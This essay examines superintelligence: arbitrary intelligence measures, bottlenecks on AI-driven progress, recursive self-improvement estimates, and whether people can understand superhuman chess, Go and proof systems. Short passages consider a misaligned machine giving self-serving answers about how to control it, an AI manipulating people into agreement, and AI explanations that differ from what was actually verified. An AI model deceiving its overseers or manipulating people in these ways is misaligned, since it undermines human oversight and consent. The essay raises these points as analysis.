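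But the result depends on the weights. If they were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, A would win by 0.43 to 0.33. In this example, A wins whenever the third environment has more than 60% of the weight. Someone who only needs the third task done should choose A whatever the totals are.

Legg and Hutter's weights are not neutral either, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a language that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action brings either full reward forever or none. An agent that happens to make the right choice scores above 0.999 however stupid it is otherwise, and one that makes the wrong choice scores below 0.001. By choosing the language, they can put the theoretically perfect agent close to the bottom of the scale, or an agent that does nothing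 close to the top. They consider such languages unnatural, but say that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones.

Even with a sensible language, the measure gives strange results. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the rest. A machine could therefore score very well by solving only simple puzzles. Legg and Hutter themselves say that humans might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Nobody can check this, because no program can compute the complexity K of every environment.

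If one agent does better than another in every environment, it ranks higher however the environments are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to this, since it requires better performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition needs the words "of interest" because Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in at least one. For any agent, someone could write an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes anything else. So a machine could be better than us at every task on a limited list, but not in every computable environment.

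Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any overall score of intelligence is arbitrary. If one model rates a system at 3.56, an about equally plausible model will give a very different number. They seem to be right about universal scores, but planners rarely need them. A health ministry that wants to know whether a machine could replace its epidemiologists can list what epidemiologists do and decide how much each task matters. The weights would reflect the ministry's priorities, and others could object to them.

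### Better for whom?

To replace a function is to do the same work by other means. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but this didn't require those people to die. Minsky's title, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", suggests the replacement of people themselves, because heirs usually inherit when someone dies. He answers that robots will inherit the Earth, but that they will be our children, and that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them".

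Minsky describes two futures. In one, people gradually replace their parts with better ones and live on as machines. In the other, they build new minds. People who live on might enjoy the improvements themselves, if they are still the same people afterwards. New minds would be separate beings, and their gains need not benefit us at all. Minsky also expects people to have the option of immortality, which would leave no obvious moment for their children to inherit.

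The roboticist Hans Moravec, from whom Minsky took the term "mind-children", was untroubled by the idea that robots would displace people. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* that Moravec expected robots to become as smart as people by 2040 and then take over as the dominant form of life, though he also thought they would love us. Moravec complained that the human form isn't designed for science, that a scientist's mental capacity is very limited, and that the brain starts to deteriorate just as the scientist starts to figure things out. These limits are a reason to want better scientists, but they are a reason to replace human beings only if science is the main thing that makes human lives worth having.

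Chalmers thinks that replacing all humans with machines would plausibly be bad for us and those we care about. He sees a case that it would be good from a neutral standpoint, if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. But the same principle would make Einstein's life worth more than his neighbour's, which most people would reject.

Intelligence may matter morally only because, in the creatures we know, it comes with other things, such as the ability to feel. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this connection might not hold in unfamiliar minds. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence can't settle whether it does, because he defines intelligence there purely in terms of behaviour, to set aside the objection that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack a mind. He believes that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a brain would share the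 important aspects of its mental life, but a superintelligence might have a completely different structure, so it could outperform us at every task planners consider without feeling anything.

People don't even agree about what would be better for themselves. When Minsky described his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends wanted to live for centuries more.

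The purpose of a replacement also limits what can count as better. If a hospital replaces its diagnosticians with a machine that makes fewer mistakes, its patients are better off. Replacing the patients with beings that never fall ill, if that were possible, would improve the hospital's statistics without helping any patient recover.

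## The view that later intelligence will overcome the practical barriers

Most people who look forward to a superintelligence want it to help people rather than replace them. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted an end to ageing, illness, pollution, hunger and poverty. In 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony" and discovering all of physics among the things he expected from AI. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, collects such predictions and finds little to support them.

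Predictions like these assume that intelligence is what we lack. If something else prevents us from curing ageing, it may also stop a more intelligent mind.

### Why the barriers might fall

The shortest argument for this view is Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

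Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Good, whose argument is about who will do the inventing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that anything the laws of nature don't forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge. Suppose that no law forbids making an old mouse young again, but that nobody could ever do it, whatever they knew. Every attempt would fail, which would be a regularity that scientists could test. Deutsch thinks such a regularity would itself be a law of nature, which contradicts the supposition. He concludes that either a law forbids making the mouse young again or we only lack the knowledge to do it.

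Deutsch's argument is less useful to planners than it seems, because he counts the available time and resources as part of the task. Making an old mouse young may be possible, but impossible within a week using one laboratory's equipment. Planners nearly always face tasks with deadlines and budgets. Superintelligence also has no special role in the argument, because Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers and could find the knowledge themselves.

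Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes the technological completion conjecture. Roughly, if people keep doing science and developing technology, they will obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide within physical laws and material constraints. On this view, the order in which people fund research affects only when they obtain each capability. Even if everyone neglects a technology, better instruments and understanding from other fields will eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort succeeds. For example, the first human genome took about 13 years to read, but a modern laboratory can read one in about a day, mostly because of better machines.

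Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or people might be able to develop it but never get round to it. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect science to stop first, perhaps after a war. The conjecture includes no dates, so a cure for ageing that arrived in 10,000 years would satisfy it. So would a cure that nobody used because, as Bostrom points out, having a capability doesn't mean using it. Altman and Kurzweil need a stronger claim, because they expect results much sooner.

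People who hold this view often point to barriers that once looked permanent. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified chemical elements in the sun from dark lines in its light. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.

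A list of barriers that people have overcome leaves out the ones that remain. Inventors spent centuries trying to build a machine that would run forever without fuel, until physicists worked out why it was impossible. Overcoming some barriers also brings little practical benefit. Physicists can now turn other metals into gold, as the alchemists hoped to, but the gold is worth far less than the electricity needed to make it.

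The people who broke these barriers had ordinary human brains. Better minds would probably break more of them, and sooner, but we can't tell from the record how many more. Deutsch holds that our ancestors could already think creatively during hundreds of thousands of years in which hardly anything changed. He blames cultures that trained every child to dread new behaviour. If he is right, capable minds can leave a barrier in place for a very long time when something other than ability holds them back.

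### The barriers that come first

A superintelligence can't remove the barriers to building the first one, so anyone who expects it to remove our barriers has to say who will remove those. Good wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and that understanding had to come from somewhere other than the machine. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so at least one of the barriers was harder to overcome than he expected.

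Genewein and colleagues list what might slow or stop progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could run out of good training data. Supplies of money, chips and energy might not grow fast enough. Research may get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Systems trained mainly on human ideas may be poor at forming new concepts from raw data. And nobody yet knows how to measure the general abilities of a system that is better than its examiners, which matters because developers rely on such measurements to improve a system. People and weaker AI systems have to get past all of these barriers, or find that they don't matter, before there is a superintelligence to help.

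Other barriers, such as ageing and the distance to other stars, don't have to be overcome before people can build a superintelligence. Energy is a barrier both before and after. A superintelligence might design much better power stations, but its makers would first have to use existing kinds of power station to run the data centres that produce it.

Good's condition that the machine be docile has to be met before the threshold, and it also involves a circularity. If the makers ask the machine how to keep it under control, an aligned machine will give its best answer, but a misaligned one may give an answer that suits its own aims, and the makers might not be able to tell the difference. So the machine can help with control only once people have solved enough of that problem to trust what it says. They could ask it for proposals that they can check themselves, but then their ability to check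 would limit how much it could help.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that progress doesn't have to come in one jump. Genewein and colleagues note that even systems less capable than a person may speed up AI research. Today's systems could help people get past the next barrier, the systems built after that could help with the following one, and so on. But this works only if the minds that exist at each stage are good enough to overcome the next barrier. If one barrier is too hard for them, they won't get to the later ones, even those that later systems would have found easy.

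Loops like this already exist, and not all of them have led to runaway growth. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip-maker Intel. Faster chips gave Intel's engineers faster computers, which helped them design still faster chips. Yet Naam observed in 2010 that Intel's growth was slowing. People were involved at every step of that loop, so it is weak evidence about a loop that might run without them. Vinding thinks removing people would matter less than it sounds. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, they would soon have to wait for hardware and energy.

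### What more thinking can change

Vinding asks what would happen if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would drive just as fast as before, and they would have the same amount of energy. They would presumably start improving both, but how far they got would depend on the obstacles they faced.

Some barriers, like Comte's, are only a lack of knowledge, and these are the ones that extra intelligence is most likely to remove. Even then, thinking alone may not be enough. Kirchhoff and Bunsen also needed a burner, a prism and samples of the elements.

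Greater intelligence would not remove the limits set by physical law. Light takes a little over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun, so someone who sent a question there would wait more than eight years for an answer, however intelligent the people at both ends were. But a greater intelligence might find that a physical law wasn't what stopped us from doing something. For example, travellers who lived for thousands of years could cross the same distance slowly.

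Physical law also limits how much people can gain from better machines. Vinding writes that most of our machines and energy technology already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. An engine at 40 per cent can become at most two and a half times as efficient, and one at 15 per cent about 6.7 times. After that, getting more work done requires more energy or more engines. Computers are an important exception, because they still use far more energy for each operation than the theoretical minimum.

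Some problems are hard because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. Suppose a research council wants the best combination of projects to fund, and the only sure method is to check every combination. With 40 projects there are about 1.1 trillion. Each extra project doubles the number, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more projects in the same time. Genewein and colleagues point out that limits of this kind often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions frequently do well with a small fraction of the computation. An approximate solution would probably satisfy the council, but some problems, such as breaking a code, require an exact answer.

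Other problems persist even though people know how to solve them. Polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, but the disease has not disappeared. To eradicate it, health workers have to reach children in war zones, and parents have to agree to vaccination. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that climate change and poverty are largely problems of this kind, because solving them requires many people and organisations to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and take no more time or money than is available. The chapter adds that there may be no such solution.

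Requiring a solution that everyone finds acceptable sets a very high standard, and governments have dealt with acid rain and leaded petrol without meeting it. A clever enough proposal can also change people's interests. If a superintelligence found a way to make clean fuel for half the price of oil, nobody would have to persuade drivers to make a sacrifice. Where no such fix exists, the superintelligence would have to get people to agree. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so it might be very good at this. But a planner has to ask how it would get their agreement, because giving people sound reasons would overcome the barrier, while manipulating them into saying yes would not produce real consent.

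The chapter also argues that a mind with the greatest possible intelligence would be no use to us, because it would need so much computing power, and so much time to sift through everything it knew, that its answers might come too late for a problem like climate change. This seems to confuse knowing a lot with thinking inefficiently. Part of being intelligent is seeing quickly what matters, as the chapter itself says of all the intelligent creatures we know. Its doubts about current technology are also dated, since they rest on work from 2024 and earlier. Genewein and colleagues now describe AI systems that have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The chapter's point about coordination still holds, because it doesn't depend on how good the systems are.

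Genewein and colleagues give their own list of limits that would bind any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the duration of experiments and the precision of measurements. They admit that the list doesn't settle whether any particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. One reason is that we often don't know what kind of barrier we face until we have overcome it. If ageing comes down to a few kinds of damage that drugs could repair, the main barrier is a lack of knowledge. But if we can only find out whether a treatment works by watching people take it for 40 years, the time this takes is a barrier too.

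### Thinking a thousand times faster

Time is the easiest of these limits to put into numbers. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than the researchers would cut the nine years to a little over three days, but the cells would still take a year to grow. The whole project would take about a year and three days, so it would go only 9.9 times faster.

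If thinking takes up only half of the ten years, the machine finishes it in less than two days and then waits five years. The project goes about twice as fast. In general, if thinking makes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (p/s + 1 − p).

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. It gives these results:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
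|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The last column matters most. Once thinking is fast, making it faster saves little time, because nearly all the remaining time goes to other parts of the task. A planner estimating how much a superintelligence would speed up a task therefore learns more from studying the task than from studying the superintelligence.

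The same arithmetic applies to AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a way of training AI that requires two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process initially accounts for half the computing cost, making one of them 1,000 times cheaper cuts the total cost almost in half. Making it 1,000 times cheaper again saves almost nothing. They expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that runs at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

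Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, listed such limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. Experiments take time because cells, animals and much of the hardware run at their own pace. Some fields lack data, as particle physics does when nobody can build a larger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People may refuse to change their habits, and the law requires steps such as clinical trials. Some things are physically impossible. Amodei nevertheless predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

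That would be a speed-up of about ten, the figure in the table for work that is 90 per cent thinking. Amodei didn't arrive at his figure this way, and nobody has measured the true share for biology, but the comparison shows how much he was assuming. If thinking made up only half of the work, and nothing could shorten the other half, even an infinitely fast mind would need at least 25 years to do what he hoped could be done in five.

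People also have to put discoveries to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new methods. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Genewein and colleagues treat such gradual change as a real possibility. In that scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet or smartphones, and societies have time to adapt.

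Some recent evidence fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others, in which nine out of ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. This could mean that firms are slow to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that the AI of those years wasn't good enough to be worth the trouble. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a better system would fix the second problem quickly. It might even be easier to adopt than a worse one, because a firm wouldn't have to reorganize to use a system that could work within its existing practices, as a new colleague can.

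### Getting round what is left

The arithmetic treats the year of growing cells as fixed. People who expect more from superintelligence object that a better mind would look for ways to shorten the wait as well as think faster. Genewein and colleagues pair every bottleneck on their list with something that might counter it. If research gets harder, for example, more capable AI might form better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments. They also suggest that a superintelligence should do in a year or less what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. If more than one of those ten years is spent waiting, it could do this only by cutting the waiting.

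Suppose the year of growing cells consists of 12 month-long experiments, and the researchers use the results of each to design the next. A better theory might let them skip ten of the experiments. The project would then take about two months, and the speed-up would rise from 9.9 to about 57. Or the machine might plan for every likely result in advance and run all 12 experiments at once. That would take one month plus the three days of thinking, for a speed-up of about 108. Either change would raise the speed-up far more than making thought another thousand times faster.

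Running 12 experiments at once takes 12 sets of equipment, so the machine would be limited by materials instead of time. Skipping ten of them requires a theory good enough to predict their results, and biologists usually get theories like that by doing experiments. The machine could simulate the cells instead, but the simulation would be only as accurate as the existing measurements of them. In this example, the work still takes at least a month even if thinking takes no time, so the speed-up can't exceed 120 unless the machine finds a shorter experiment.

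So the speed-up could be from 2 times to over 100 times, depending on facts about the task that people can partly investigate now. For example, they could look at how many past experiments a better theory would have made unnecessary, or how often researchers waited for one result before starting the next experiment.

Chess gives a rough measure of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger side can start with fewer pieces. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, with a small handicap in each, such as a missing pawn. Komodo won the match 2.5–1.5. In 2020 it played six games without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Smerdon, who beat it 5–1. Players usually value a knight at about three pawns. So in these few games, skill well above any human's was roughly enough to make up for a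 pawn, but not nearly enough to make up for a knight. Developers have since trained programs specially to play with fewer pieces, and these do much better with such handicaps, particularly in fast games.

These results depend on the opponent. A program that starts a knight down has to set difficult problems and wait for the human to go wrong. Against a club player, who makes more mistakes, it could give away much more than a knight. The results are some guide to contests between people and machines but a poor guide to curing diseases, because cells in a dish don't make mistakes that a cleverer researcher could exploit. There the machine can gain only by finding a shorter route to a cure, and we don't know in advance whether one exists.

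### How close AI is to speeding itself up

The barriers people can study today are those on the way to superintelligence, and Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI is getting past them by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. In their main loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more of the research, and the research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if each cycle produces a larger gain than the one that started it.

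To check this, they multiply three numbers. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They put this at about 1, because both seem to have been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, which they estimate at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. The third, r, is how much one extra point on that index adds to research effort. The condition is

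1 × r × 6.5 > 1,

so r has to be more than about 0.15. In other words, each extra point has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to produce a gain of that size.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about the third number, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster. More recently, staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

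On these figures the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. The true return may even be below 9 per cent, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gains. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The estimate that algorithms and research effort grow at the same rate also comes from older data. The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is probably smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so it would be rash to rely on it for long.

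Even if AI does start to speed up its own improvement, it may not overcome the barriers that most people care about. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think an acceleration is more likely to come first in fields where results are easy to verify, such as software and mathematics. A computer can check within minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster, but checking whether a drug slows ageing takes far longer. AI could then solve famous mathematical problems while medicine advanced at about its old pace. They add that progress in narrow abilities might spill over into broad ones, for instance if AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

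The loop could also run short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements so far help mainly in very large training runs. If future improvements are like this, an AI system could invent excellent algorithms and its makers would still have to wait for enough computers to use them. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were working on large runs, and that they might find other kinds if computing power stopped growing.

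Chips also need data centres, and residents can object to having them nearby. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A superintelligence might be very good at persuading residents, but people may first need those data centres to build it.

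## Can people follow what stronger machines do?

Chess and Go programs play far better than any human, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Each of these systems outperforms people only in a narrow field, so none is a superintelligence. But they let us test on a small scale whether people can understand the ideas of something that outperforms them.

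### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers and uses them to evaluate the position, while its search explores possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

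The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed to another player, human or machine, to help it solve a task. To find one, they took a position in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to several others. They then searched for a set of weights that made the weighted total of the numbers in a layer of the network higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 on a rejected one. Giving the second number a weight of one and the others zero produces totals of 5 and 3, so those weights meet the requirement. The real layers contain up to 16,384 numbers, and the method favours solutions in which most of the weights are zero.

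This produces many candidates, and Schut and colleagues kept fewer than 20 of every 1,000. They first dropped any concept that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from example positions and apply to new ones. That removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

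The four grandmasters in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

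| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52, or 25%, to 24 out of 51, or 47%.

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took an extra move, but it drew the pawn forward and left a weakness near Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it provoked. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of the four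 new ones afterwards.

### How much the chess study shows

The study had no control group of grandmasters. Someone who spends hours on strange positions might do better on the next set just from expecting counterintuitive answers, without learning a particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They did include a control when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept. Giving a few grandmasters random positions too would have made the human result far more convincing.

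The numbers are also small. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the average gain very unlikely to be due to chance. But the results vary too much across concepts for so small an error. With this pattern of gains and losses, the usual formula gives at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than twice the error, so there is some evidence of learning, but less than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

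If the grandmasters did learn something, it was mostly a skill. The method doesn't produce names or descriptions for the concepts, so the grandmasters received none. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies. The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's reasons for a particular move, and sometimes find a similar move themselves, but nobody could state the general idea that connected the positions.

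One concept was giving up material for space. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance but missed some of the subtleties behind it. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster rejected the correct move because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people may need more examples to learn this concept, and that they give more weight to material and the king's safety than AlphaZero does.

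We can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human players, because it selected concepts that a weaker player could learn. We can't infer this from the 97.6% figure either, because many of the discarded candidates were probably useless outside one position or already familiar to people.

People also had an advantage, because AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with theirs. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network, even though nobody taught it any. Presumably it learned them because noticing an exposed king, for example, helps any player win. A grandmaster therefore already has most of the vocabulary needed to follow an explanation. A machine that worked on problems nobody had studied might have much less in common with us.

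### Go players after AlphaGo

Go is a larger test, because thousands of people have studied with superhuman programs for years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. After losing 3–0 to a later version in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later.

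*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating at 5,185 and notes that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

People have nevertheless learned from these programs. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, summarises the main studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

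The rise could have had other causes, but Shin and colleagues had something like a control group in Go players doing military service in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. These players didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. In a later paper, from 2023, Shin and colleagues found that players were also making more novel moves, not just repeating old openings with fewer mistakes, and that novelty was associated with better decisions after the programs appeared.

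It is harder to say how much they understood. These studies use a Go program to rate moves, so a player who had memorised the program's top-rated openings would score well without knowing why they worked. Since 2017, human moves have increasingly matched the programs' moves, and *Hybrid social learning* suggests that players may be copying them. Michelle Kim's article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* reports that even top players don't understand all of the programs' moves. One told her that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling". Another person she quotes says that the best players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the moves.

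A gut feeling that helps a player win games is a kind of knowledge, and human masters have always had it about their own moves. But it is of limited use for deciding whether to follow a machine's advice. That requires knowing when the advice might be wrong, and a gut feeling trained on the machine's moves will tend to be wrong when the machine is.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

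Even superhuman Go programs can have weaknesses that people can understand and exploit. In 2023 Wang, Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could easily beat this second program. It won against KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Strong amateurs could learn this method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

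This complicates the idea of a mind "far above" ours. A rating measures how well a player does against its usual opponents. KataGo's rating is far above any human's, but there are positions that people understand and KataGo judges worse than a careful beginner would.

Some superhuman systems may not have a weakness that people can find. Wang and colleagues needed a great many games against a fixed copy of KataGo to find the trick, and a more general system might notice that it was losing and change its play. Bostrom's definition also requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, which a system with such weaknesses might not meet. But current systems give us no reason to assume that superhuman performance comes with superhuman judgement in every situation.

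### Why checking can be easier than finding

Chess and Go players have no quick way to prove that a machine's move is the best. They can follow the continuations it shows them, but there are always others to check. In mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

Suppose someone asks you for two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 2,021,027. If you try each prime number in turn, starting with 2, you will succeed on the 169th attempt, with 1,009. But if someone tells you the answer is 1,009 times 2,003, you can check it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows very quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time, and a laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second.

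Someone checking an answer doesn't have to trust whoever found it or know how they found it. A superintelligence might factor numbers by a method no human could follow, and a schoolchild could still confirm the results. This is somewhat reassuring for planners, but only for questions whose answers are easy to check.

A mathematical proof extends the idea to other kinds of question. Nobody can check by multiplication that every even number has some property, because there are infinitely many. But a proof has a finite number of steps, and a reader can check that each one follows from the ones before. If the steps are small enough, a computer can do this too. The programming language Lean is now the most common way to write proofs for computers to check. A small part of it, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. Mathematicians trust the kernel partly because,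 as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

### The four-colour theorem

Before computers, a person had to follow a proof's reasoning to check it, so whoever checked a proof usually understood it. That changed in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour.

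The plan of their proof is simple. Appel and Haken assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest one. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that, for each arrangement, any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if some smaller map without it can. Every map smaller than the smallest one that needs five colours can be coloured with four, so that map can be too. This contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five colours.

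Many mathematicians were unhappy with this, because nobody could check all the cases by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished translating a full proof of the theorem into a form that a proof checker could verify. That removed nearly all doubt about whether the theorem was true, but it did little to explain why four colours are enough. As far as anyone can tell from the proof, they are enough because every case in a long list happens to work out.

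But Appel and Haken understood the plan. The computer did only routine calculations that they had designed. In 2026 AI systems began to contribute ideas as well.

### Navier–Stokes, proved before anyone could explain it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that they do. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem permits.

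About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper, along with a version in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost between $6 million and $10 million. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the result because the Lean code had passed the check, but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

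Part of this difficulty comes from bad writing rather than from ideas people can't understand. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Mathematicians had also been close to an answer themselves, which suggests that the proof's ideas weren't far from their own.

A more serious problem emerged in October, when a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. In that case, a mathematician who spent weeks on the paper would have been studying an argument that no computer had checked.

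People who want to understand a stronger machine will often ask it for an explanation, but the explanation may not be the reasoning that the machine relied on or that anyone verified. In mathematics, a team can compare the explanation with the reasoning line by line. If a machine recommended a change in interest rates and gave a clear, sensible explanation, economists might have nothing to compare it with.

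### Hundreds of results, and a theory of physics

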